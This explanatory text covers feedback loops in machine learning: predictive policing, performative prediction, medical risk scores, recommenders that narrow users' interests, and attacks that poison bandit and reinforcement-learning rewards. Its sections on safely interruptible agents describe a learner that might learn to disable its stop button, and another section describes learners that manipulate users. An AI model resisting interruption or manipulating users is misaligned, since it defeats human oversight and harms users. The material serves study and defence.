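It is better for the operator to choose conversations at random, ask those users for a rating, and ignore votes that people volunteer. At a 5 per cent sampling rate, an attacker who has prepared 100 conversations would get to rate only about five of them. The operator would also hear from some users who give ratings only when asked, although many would still not reply.

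The system must not be able to influence the sample either. Composer could escape a bad result by making a broken tool call, because Cursor threw those examples away. If the operator picks the conversations before they begin and counts every one, however it ends, neither a user nor the system can keep a bad result out of the training data.

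## Finding loops in which the system changes its own data

A system can drift when its own decisions determine what it later observes, even if nobody attacks it, its users give honest feedback and the world around it stays the same. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a recommender learns little about videos it doesn't show. When such a system trains on the data it does collect, its outputs shape its next version, creating a feedback loop.

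### Patrols that create their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes crimes that officers discover on patrol from those that residents report. Officers can only discover crimes where the software sends them, so records of discovered crimes depend on the software's earlier decisions.

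In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer happens to find the first crime in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the officer now goes to A on two-thirds of days. If the next crime is also in A, this rises to three-quarters. In the long run A's share of the patrols settles at a random level, so the officer never learns that the crime rates are equal. With this starting urn, every level from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

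Now suppose that the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each area's share of crime, so B should get 11/21 of them, or 52 per cent. If B's share of the balls is x, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

This is higher than x whenever both colours are in the urn. It is 52 per cent when x is 50 per cent, 62 per cent when x is 60 per cent, and 91 per cent when x is 90 per cent. New records therefore keep raising B's share, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100 per cent.

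The proof doesn't establish how quickly this happens. Ignoring chance, if the urn starts with 10 balls of each colour, B's share reaches two-thirds only after about 30,000 recorded crimes. The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more. It also runs faster when the system discards old records, because new records then make up more of its data.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, removing 1 per cent of the balls each day. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The busier one should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting all of them. Giving equal weight to residents' reports reduced the error, though by their formula the busier area would still get about 60 per cent. Even this smaller error depends on residents everywhere reporting crime at its true rate.

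### Correcting the patrol records

The correction is to discard records from each area in proportion to how often officers go there. Suppose both areas have a 10 per cent crime rate, and the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. The officer records about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dropping 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's leaves 9 from each, which matches their equal crime rates.

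The filter works without any change to the software because it acts only on the input data. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial product that several US police forces have used. Without the filter, PredPol's predictions varied wildly between runs and did not approach the right ratio. With it, they fluctuated around the right ratio but were still noisy.

The filter can't correct records that were already misleading. If officers are quicker to record an offence in one area than another, the filtered data will still contain that difference. Residents' reports can mislead too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which the software learned only from victims' reports. It predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims report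 less, whatever the true crime rate.

Most of the evidence for these loops comes from simulations. A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when analysts chose them. But Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not measure where patrols ended up after long use. Their simulation of 300 days in Baltimore compared PredPol-style software with the older practice of sending officers to places with many past crimes. The software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. The older practice also had a loop, so an operator would not avoid the problem by rejecting the software.

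### When repeated retraining settles

Predictive policing is one case in which a prediction changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. The paper's example is a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the data that people generate while a system with weights θ is in use. Retraining then picks the weights with the lowest average loss on the data from the last version:

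θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(θ, z), with z drawn from D(θ(t))

Whether this process settles depends on three numbers.

- The sensitivity, ε, measures how strongly the data react to the system. If the weights change by an amount d, the data move by at most εd on average.
- β limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when the data or the weights change by one unit.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. When the weights change by one unit, the gradient changes by at least γ.

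Suppose the weights of two versions differ by d. The data then differ by at most εd, which changes the gradient by at most βεd. Because the loss curves by at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβd/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the settling point by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1 and the process settles on a single version, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable.

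Suppose a bakery predicts how many loaves it will sell and puts that many on its shelves. Full shelves attract buyers, so if the prediction is θ, average sales are 10 + εθ. With the squared loss (z − θ)², where z is actual sales, β and γ are both 2, so the limit for ε is 1. The best prediction is the average of the latest sales, which gives θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t).

| Retraining | Prediction if ε = 0.5 | Prediction if ε = 1.2 |
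|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Long run | Approaches 20 | Never settles |

At ε = 0.5, the distance from 20 halves each time. At ε = 1.2, every increase in the prediction raises sales by more than that increase, so the next increase is larger. A real bakery's sales would eventually stop growing because it would run out of customers, but it could have spent a lot on flour by then.

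People who ignore the system make the condition easier to meet. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data does not react, ε only has to be below γ/((1 − α)β). Suppose a quarter of the bakery's shops sell 10 loaves on average whatever the shelves look like, and ε is 1.2 in the others. Average sales across all the shops are then 10 + 0.9θ, and the prediction settles at 100.

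Like the regret bound, this guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, though a network may still settle in practice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining may not settle if any of the guarantee's assumptions fails.

### Settling in a bad place

A stable version is the best one for the data it produces, but a different version might produce better data and perform better overall. The urn that sends every patrol to B is stable because no officer is in A to record anything that would change it.

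Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the stable version can even be the worst one available. In their example the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, and the data always equal εθ. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each time, so it settles at 0. The loss in use is −0.25θ², which is highest at exactly that point. (The loss here can be negative, and lower is better.)

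| Version (θ) | Loss on the previous version's data | Loss once in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | −1.00 |
| 1.5 | −1.13 | −0.56 |
| 1.125 | −0.63 | −0.32 |

Before each release, the new version has a lower loss on recent data than the version it will replace (−1.13 against −1.00, then −0.63 against −0.56), but it does worse once people react to it. An operator who tested each version only on recent data would approve every release, even though the releases lead to the worst result. To see the decline, the operator would have to compare the versions' losses in use over several releases.

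This happens when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which is inside the range where retraining is sure to settle. A system that has stopped changing is therefore easier to test but isn't necessarily good.

### People who adjust to the rule

In many loops, people deliberately change their data to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can buy books that nobody reads. Like spammers who reword their messages, these parents aren't poisoning the system, but if the school retrains the system on their data, it learns that books predict success less well than they used to.

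Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant then changes their data only if the change costs less than a favourable decision is worth. Suppose the school requires 100 books, a book costs $5 and parents value a place at $400. Parents will buy up to 79 books, so any home with at least 21 can qualify. A school that anticipates this can require 179 books, so that only homes that started with at least 100 will qualify.

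The higher requirement selects the right pupils, but some honest families now have to buy books they don't want. A family with 100 books, which the original rule would have accepted, has to spend $395. A rule based on something hard to fake, such as an in-person exam, would avoid much of this expense.

Keeping the rule secret is as unreliable here as it is against attackers. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) tests an alternative in which the operator publishes two rules and picks one at random for each case. Over a middle range of gaming costs, a mixture of two decision trees did better than the best single tree. The mixture kept its advantage when people pooled what they had observed, whereas approaches that hide a fixed rule lost theirs.

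Anticipating people's reactions requires an estimate of how difficult or expensive each change would be for them. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when their estimates were partly wrong and spammers gamed the system only a little. But they prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable without assumptions about how difficult or expensive changes are, so an operator with a complicated system will probably have to settle for an approximate answer.

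### Gaining by changing the users

A recommender built to predict clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict, for example by narrowing their interests or driving away people with unusual tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learners find the second way.

In a simple first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes its expected error in the current round. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The learner can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger error now. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not do this, because each update depends only on the current error.

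The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the copies' settings. With large populations, the learners often made the dishonest prediction even though the loss was the same, because selection favoured learners that had made their own later rounds easier.

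They then built a simulated news service. Showing a user an article made users of the same type more interested in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. In 20 trials, they compared ordinary training with population-based training, using 20 learners and selecting among them every 10 steps. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically narrowed to a single type after a few hundred steps. Among learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those from population-based training changed their users more than equally accurate learners from ordinary training.

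Krueger and colleagues built these reactions into the simulated users, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily a recommender can change real people. It shows that the method of selection can matter as much as the reward. A company that repeatedly runs month-long A/B tests and keeps the version with the most engagement is also selecting over long periods, so it could end up with versions that change their users, even if each was trained only to predict the next click. Flattery learned from users' votes is a related problem, but in that case the reward itself favours flattery.

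One remedy is to move learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner benefits from the changes it caused. This brought the dishonest behaviour close to normal levels in the simple tests, but it did not work in the simulated news service.

### Loops in live recommenders and chatbots

The best recent measurement comes from a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of its users. Each user got at most one boosted video. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

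The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. The recommendations had changed too. Over those eight weeks, videos about games took up a 3.9 per cent larger share of the feed than in the comparison group, and videos about books took up a 2.4 per cent smaller share.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users and so had never learned that those users liked them. The campaign supplied this information, and the recommender kept using it. Because the platform chose the users at random, the campaign clearly caused the changes. It is less certain how much came from the recommender learning and how much from users acquiring new tastes, since people also became more likely to watch the videos the feed offered them. A stronger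 test would have kept the recommender frozen for some of the users who received the campaign.

The evidence is weaker for language models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model in which a chatbot learns its users' opinions and repeats them, and the users treat its answers as independent evidence. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the chatbot's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group never reaches the truth, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1.

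Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of this in about 838,000 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 people. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages. The trend turned downwards at all three changes of model version they could test. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant. They say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, so the data are consistent with a loop but don't establish one.

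A language model can also train on text that it or other models wrote. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes how this can make models' output more uniform and cause rare words and expressions to disappear. This loop can operate even if people's opinions don't change.

### Medical models that prevent what they predict

A medical risk model that helps doctors prevent illness can make its own future training data misleading. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with a high score, which lowers their risk. If the hospital then retrains the model on its records, the new score underestimates the danger, because aspirin kept many high-risk women healthy.

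Suppose that 10 per cent of a group would develop pre-eclampsia without aspirin and 4 per cent with it (these figures are invented), and that doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 5 per cent. The first model predicts 10 per cent, so doctors treat the whole group. The second model learns from the treated patients and predicts 4 per cent, so doctors stop treatment and the rate returns to 10 per cent. The third model learns from the untreated patients and predicts 10 per cent, so doctors prescribe aspirin again. If the cycle continues, doctors leave the group untreated under every second model, even though each model accurately describes the records it learned from.

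If doctors adjust treatment gradually, the score may settle instead, which can also harm patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with full treatment. The score might settle at 30 per cent, because doctors respond to that score with mild treatment, and mild treatment keeps the risk at 30 per cent. The prediction is correct, but the patient needed more treatment.

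Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a medical model is helping. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If staff respond in time, the pressure never falls, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Conversely, if doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model predicts will die, some of those patients may die as a result, which makes the model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can cause harm in this way without any loss of accuracy, and that a drop in its ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones may be a sign that the model is helping.

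Health services already face this problem. In Scotland, family doctors can see a score for each patient's risk of emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that the team developing the fourth version of the score had to consider that doctors might already be acting on the third.

### Random choices and logged probabilities

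An operator can start looking for loops by asking whether each kind of record in the training data would be different if the system had made different decisions. Records of arrests, clicks or patients' recoveries might be different, but weather readings would not.

If the answer is yes, the operator can measure the effect by making some decisions at random. The bakery could predict 20 loaves in some randomly chosen shops and 24 in others. If average sales are 20 in the first group and 22 in the second, ε is about 0.5. Large companies routinely run such experiments. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment in which Netflix randomly changed which titles it recommended to eight groups of about a million users each.

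Random decisions also supply data about options the system would otherwise ignore. A police force could send a tenth of its patrols to random areas and compare crime rates using only those visits. Small differences take many visits to detect, however, and reliably telling a 10 per cent rate from an 11 per cent rate takes about 15,000 to each area. A force that makes 50 random visits a day, split between two areas, would need about 600 days. Until then, the force has little reason to send most of its patrols to one of them.

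The operator should also log the probability of each decision when the system makes it, because the probabilities are hard to work out once the system's weights have changed. The operator can then count each record as one divided by the probability of the decision that produced it. In the earlier example, 90 crimes from an area that received 90 per cent of patrols count as 100, and so do 10 crimes from an area that received 10 per cent. This corrects for the same imbalance as Ensign and colleagues' filter without discarding records.

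These corrections fail for anything the system never does. *FairSense* (2025) simulates a police force that always sends extra officers to the 50 areas with the highest predicted crime. Every other area has no chance of getting extra officers, and weighting cannot replace the missing records. Very small probabilities also cause problems, because a single crime in an area with a 1 per cent chance of a visit would count as 100. Giving every option a minimum probability solves both problems, provided that every option is safe enough to try.

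If the system trains on experimental data, the data can start a new loop, as the sleep campaign showed. An operator that only wants to measure an effect should keep the results out of the training data.

### Groups outside the loop

When random decisions would be dangerous, the operator can instead leave some people outside the system's influence. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients according to best practice without a score, and the hospital trains the next version of the system on their records. Patients who had a score but received no treatment cannot replace this group, because their doctors had reasons for not treating them.

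Patients in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, which is a serious ethical objection. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that without such a group, every patient would eventually get a less accurate score. A larger group makes the next version more accurate but leaves more people without the score. Under their assumptions, the total harm with a group of well-chosen size grows only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. A population eight times as large therefore has four times the total harm, or half as much per patient. The argument is stronger for a national health service than for a small hospital, and weak where the score prevents many deaths.

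A recommender's operator can do this at less risk by giving a random group of users a frozen version of the system. If these users' interests stay varied while other users' interests narrow, the learning system is probably the cause. The two groups must not influence each other much, which is hard to ensure on a social network where users share what they have seen.

### Simulation before release

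Some loops take years to develop, and by then the harm may be permanent. An operator can look for them before release by simulating those years. In the simulation, the operator models how people react, lets the system make decisions, retrains it on the results and repeats this many times. The operator should vary the assumptions it is least sure of, such as how often residents report crimes, and simulate the existing practice in the same way for comparison.

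Results from one place may not apply to another. Earlier simulations of Oakland found that predictive policing software sent too many patrols to areas where minorities lived. In Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found that patrols in some cases shifted towards White neighbourhoods instead. Baltimore police relying on the Oakland result could have looked for bias in the wrong neighbourhoods.

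## Testing an acting system against people who change its surroundings

Some systems learn from the results of their actions. A delivery robot tries a route and records how the trip went, and an advertising system shows an ad and records whether anyone clicked. People can mislead these systems by changing those results, without tampering with the training data. If somebody keeps stepping in front of the robot, it will accurately record that its trips were slow, so a filter that looks for false data won't catch these records.

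### Two day traders and a market maker

A Norwegian court case shows how little it can take to influence an automated system. In late 2007 and early 2008, two day traders, Peder Veiby and Svend Egil Larsen, traded against a program owned by the broker Timber Hill. The program was a market maker, meaning it offered to both buy and sell certain shares on the Oslo exchange and earned the difference between its two prices.

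The two men did not know each other, but each had noticed the same weakness. According to the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, Norges Høyesterett (2012), the program moved both of its prices after every trade, however many shares had changed hands. A trader could buy a large block at the normal price, push the price up with a few small purchases, and sell the block back to the program. With invented numbers, it might go like this:

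| Trade | Price per share (kroner) | Program's next buying and selling prices |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 99 and 101 |
| Trader buys 1,000 shares | 101 | 100 and 102 |
| Trader buys 10 shares, four times | 102, 103, 104, 105 | 104 and 106 |
| Trader sells 1,000 shares | 104 | 103 and 105 |
| Trader sells the other 40 | 103 | 102 and 104 |

The trader spends 105,140 kroner and gets back 108,120, a profit of 2,980. If the program had moved its prices in proportion to the size of each trade, the small purchases would hardly have changed the prices and the trader would have lost money. The method worked best in shares that few other people traded, and the sequence usually took only a few minutes.

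Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 cases of market manipulation and Larsen with 30. Their gross gains were about 243,000 and 156,000 kroner. Oslo's district court convicted both in October 2010, gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated most of the money. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

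All five judges agreed that the trades met the law's definition of market manipulation, a point the prosecutor emphasised to colleagues a month later (Knudsen, 2012, *Robotsaken*). The majority acquitted the men "with doubt" because they had traded openly, had little potential to harm the wider market, and had used a method that the court's experts said the market generally accepted. The minority answered that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped. The program could not correct itself, so the traders could continue for months.

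Timber Hill's program adjusted its prices by a fixed rule and, unlike a modern learner, never changed that rule in response to losses. Information Age reported that Larsen told a newspaper, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." A program that learned from its losses might have corrected this weakness by itself, but it would also have given the traders a new one to exploit, because people who control a learner's results can influence which rule it adopts.

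### Steering a learner that tries options

The simplest system that learns from its own actions is a bandit algorithm. In each round it picks one of several options, such as news articles to show, and learns the reward for that option only. It has to balance using the option that has done best so far against trying others that might be better.

One common method, ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the best average but occasionally picks one at random. Another, called UCB, gives each option i a score in round t and picks the highest:

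score = average reward of i + 3σ√(ln t / N(i))

Here N(i) is the number of times the learner has tried option i, and σ measures how much the rewards vary. The second term is a bonus that makes the learner return to options it has rarely tried.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how an attacker can make either method choose a bad option almost all the time. The attacker can change rewards before the learner sees them. Whenever the learner tries an option other than the attacker's target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the target's by a margin Δ. The attacker never changes the target's rewards.

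The learner then returns to another option only when its bonus makes up for the gap, which requires 3σ√(ln t / N(i)) to be at least Δ. Rearranging this gives

N(i) ≤ 9σ² ln t / Δ²

Jun and colleagues prove that over T rounds UCB tries each other option at most this many times plus two, with t set to T. If σ and Δ are both 0.1, the bound is about 85 tries in 10,000 rounds and 126 in a million. The attacker interferes only in those rounds, so total tampering grows with the logarithm of T. An attacker who tried to raise the target's rewards instead would have to tamper in nearly every round.

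In one simulation, an ε-greedy learner had two options with average rewards of 0.1 and 0. Over 10,000 rounds, it chose the worse option 6 times without an attack and 9,994 times under attack. The learner explored less and less over time, so the attacker had at most about six rewards to change.

This attacker sees each choice and its reward before the reward reaches the learner, and can change the reward by any amount. An intruder in the operator's data pipeline might be able to do that. Members of the public usually can't, although some can interfere at another point. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020) considers an attacker who leaves the rewards alone and changes which action the system carries out. If the learner chooses option A and the attacker substitutes the worst option, the learner records the bad result as A's. Here too, an attacker who knows which option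 is worst needs to do this only about log T times.

### Fake ratings at the right moment

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a weaker and more realistic attacker, who can't alter anyone's feedback but can add fake ratings within the normal range. For example, someone who wants an app to recommend a particular restaurant could open accounts and give competing restaurants one star.

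One test of the attack used a simulated UCB learner that recommended one of ten films, using average ratings from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The attacker's target was the least popular film. The attacker waited until the learner had tried another film about 345 times, then added enough of the lowest possible ratings to pull its average well below the target's. With that many ratings, the film's bonus stays at or below 0.3 until round one million, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. If the gap between the two averages is larger than 0.3, the learner will not choose the film again before then.

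The learner chose the least popular film in 99.68 per cent of a million rounds. Limiting the attacker to batches of ten fake ratings, with pauses between them, did not change this figure. When the attacker submitted the same number of fake ratings at random times, the figure was 0.02 per cent. This is probably because most of the randomly timed ratings arrived after the learner had collected many thousands of honest ones for the better films. An operator that publishes how many ratings each item has may therefore help attackers time their fake ratings.

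The learner in this experiment accepted every rating without checking it, so the result shows what can happen to an undefended system. Zeng and colleagues also note that if honest ratings keep arriving for films the system did not recommend, those ratings dilute the fake ones, and the attacker may have to keep adding more fake ratings for as long as the system runs.

An operator can produce a similar effect by keeping the rate of exploration from falling towards zero. If an ε-greedy learner with two options explores at random in 1 per cent of a million rounds, it will try the option that the attacker wants to suppress in about 5,000 of those rounds. The attacker has to tamper with the reward in every one of them to keep that option's average down. If the learner instead explores with probability 1/t in round t, as it did in the simulation by Jun and colleagues, there are only about seven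 such rounds. When nobody is attacking, the extra exploration makes the learner choose the worse option about 5,000 more times. If that option's average reward is 0.1 lower, the operator loses about 500 in total reward over the million rounds.

### Learners that tolerate some tampering

Other researchers have redesigned the learner itself. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) addresses a weakness of UCB and similar methods, which base most of their decisions on a few early results. A small amount of early tampering can make them permanently abandon the best option.

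Their learner runs several copies of a simpler method and picks one at random to handle each round. The fast copies handle many rounds and soon reach a conclusion, while the slow copies handle few and so receive little of the tampering. If the attacker's changes add up to 100, for example, a copy that handles 1 per cent of the rounds receives about 1 on average. When a slow copy rules out an option, all the faster copies drop it too, so the slow copies' more reliable conclusions eventually replace those of the faster ones.

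To measure the tampering, Lykouris and colleagues take the largest change the attacker made to any option's reward in each round and add these up to get a total, C. With two options whose average rewards differ by Δ, the learner's expected loss over T rounds is at most a constant times

(2C + ln T) · ln(2T) / Δ

The learner does not need to know C in advance. With a million rounds and Δ = 0.1, the bound (ignoring the constant) is about 2,000 without tampering and about 31,000 when C is 100. Choosing the worse option every time would lose 100,000. The bound therefore still offers protection, but a fairly small amount of tampering weakens it considerably.

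Lykouris and colleagues also prove that any learner whose losses grow only with log T on honest data will, in some situations, lose an amount proportional to the tampering. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved on their method, and researchers have since adapted the approach to many other kinds of bandit problem. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists several of these adaptations and adds another.

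This is compatible with the attack by Jun and colleagues, in which a tiny amount of tampering was enough to control the learner, because the two results assume different attackers. Jun's attacker sees which option the learner has picked before tampering. The attacker in the model of Lykouris and colleagues knows how likely the learner is to pick each option but has to commit to any changes before it picks one. If the learner tries an option once in a hundred rounds, this attacker must tamper in all hundred to be sure of affecting that one, and every change counts towards C.

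The guarantee therefore suits threats such as click fraud, in which a bot runs searches and never clicks on a competitor's ad, so that the ad looks unpopular. Click fraud fits because the bot has to run each search before it knows which ad will appear. The guarantee also covers accidents, such as building work that makes a good restaurant unpleasant for a month. Lykouris and colleagues also had fake reviews by competitors in mind, but the attacker in their model can only alter the rewards in each round, not add extra ones. The guarantee therefore does not cover fake accounts that add ratings for any item at any time, as in the attack by Zeng and colleagues. It also does not cover an intruder who sees each choice before acting.

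### When an action changes the next situation

A bandit algorithm faces the same set of options in every round. In reinforcement learning, an action can also change the system's next situation, or state. The system learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. An attacker can change both the rewards and the transitions, which are how likely each action is to lead to each state.

Suppose a delivery robot is either free to move or blocked at the start of each period. When it is free, it can take a short route through a busy square or a long route through back streets.

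| | Reward | Chance of being blocked next | Share of time free | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 30% | 75% | 7.5 |
| Long route | 8 | 10% | 90% | 7.2 |

A blocked robot earns no reward and has a 90 per cent chance of getting free by the next period. In the long run it becomes blocked as often as it gets free, so if p is the chance that a free robot becomes blocked in a given period, the share of time it spends free is 0.9/(0.9 + p). The average reward is that share multiplied by the reward for the route, and it is slightly higher for the short route.

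A thief who wants the robot to take the back streets starts blocking it in the square. If the chance of being blocked there rises from 30 to 36 per cent, the short route's average reward falls to 7.1, and the long route becomes the best policy. The best policy changes at 35 per cent, which is one extra blockage in every 20 trips.

The thief could also attack the rewards, perhaps by making false complaints about deliveries that came by the short route. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for how far the reward must fall to reverse the robot's decision. The short route's advantage is divided by the share of time the robot spends in the state where it makes the choice. Here the result is (7.5 − 7.2)/0.75 = 0.4, so any reward below 9.6 is low enough.

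The attack lowers the average reward only from 7.5 to 7.2, so it does little harm by the operator's measure. Little is lost because a small change can reverse a decision only when the two options are already nearly equal. But the attacker may care about something the reward leaves out, such as which street the robot uses. An operator who monitors only the average reward could easily miss the attack.

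Rakhsha and colleagues prove that an attacker who can change rewards freely can always make a chosen policy the best one. Changing transitions, meaning which state each action leads to, does not always work. If every action in every state earned the same reward, for example, it would make no difference where the system ended up. In a simulation with four states, attacks on transitions became impossible once the attacker wanted the chosen policy to outperform the others by more than 0.85, while attacks on rewards still worked but required larger changes. An extended version of the paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha and Radanovic, 2020), covers attackers who can change both.

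They also show how an attacker can keep interference low against a system that is still learning. The attacker leaves the results of the policy it wants alone and interferes only when the learner does something else. A learner with low regret departs from that policy less and less often, so the attacker's average interference per step falls towards zero. The thief would have to block the robot often at first, but later only on the rare occasions when it tried the square again. As with the seller who exploited a no-regret buyer, the attack relies on the learner being good at learning. The attacker needs to know how the robot's surroundings work, but not which algorithm the robot uses.

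### Operators who keep stopping the robot

People with good intentions also change what a system learns. Suppose staff often press a stop button when the robot enters the square because a market is on and they worry about the crowd. They want the robot to stop on those occasions without learning to avoid the square or, worse, the staff. But the robot earns less reward when a trip is interrupted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) explains that a system that expects to lose reward in this way might eventually learn to disable the button. The institute was presenting work by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford.

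Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions do not teach it to prevent them or to seek them out. Whether a system has this property can depend on a small detail of its update rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After the system takes the action, receives a reward R and arrives in a new state s′, each method moves the estimate towards a target:

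- **Q-learning:** R + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- **Sarsa:** R + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the system actually takes next

Suppose crossing the square is worth 10, stopping there is worth 0, and the long route is worth 8. Entering the square earns nothing by itself. Staff stop the robot on half of its visits. Q-learning uses the best next action, which is to keep going, so it values entering the square at 10. Sarsa uses the action that actually happens next, which is a stop half the time, so it values entering at 5. The Q-learning robot therefore keeps using the square, while the Sarsa robot switches to the long route.

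Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The changed version uses the action the system would have chosen instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

The result depends on how the robot records a stop. If its log shows that the robot chose to keep going and then received no reward, Q-learning will also lower its estimate for the square. To prevent this, the log has to show that someone else chose the action. The robot also needs some uninterrupted trips to learn the value of crossing the square.

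Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. If staff stop a safely interruptible robot because the square really is dangerous, it will keep going back, and they will have to keep stopping it. The operator needs a separate way to teach the robot about the danger, such as a penalty for entering crowds.

### Friend or foe

Changes in a system's surroundings may come from people who want to harm it, people who want to help it, or people who don't care about it. In 2017, DeepMind researchers published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated environments that included an early test of whether a learner could cope with all three. In this "friend or foe" test, an agent enters a room with two boxes, only one of which contains a reward, and opens one. In one room, a friend predicts the agent's choice from its past behaviour and puts the reward in that box. In another, a foe makes the same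 prediction and puts the reward in the other box. In the third, the reward's position is random.

With the friend, the agent should stick to one box, because the friend will learn to fill it. Against the foe, sticking to one box will end up earning nothing, while choosing by coin toss will find the reward half the time. But a coin toss misses half the rewards with the friend, so no single strategy works well in both rooms.

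The test is now mainly of historical interest. Its rooms are far simpler than a city street, where the delivery robot may meet a thief, a helpful shopkeeper and hundreds of indifferent pedestrians on the same trip. But it still shows why operators should be cautious about making a system treat every change as hostile, because a system that randomises all its choices to confuse attackers also loses the benefits of cooperation.

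### Deceived or retrained

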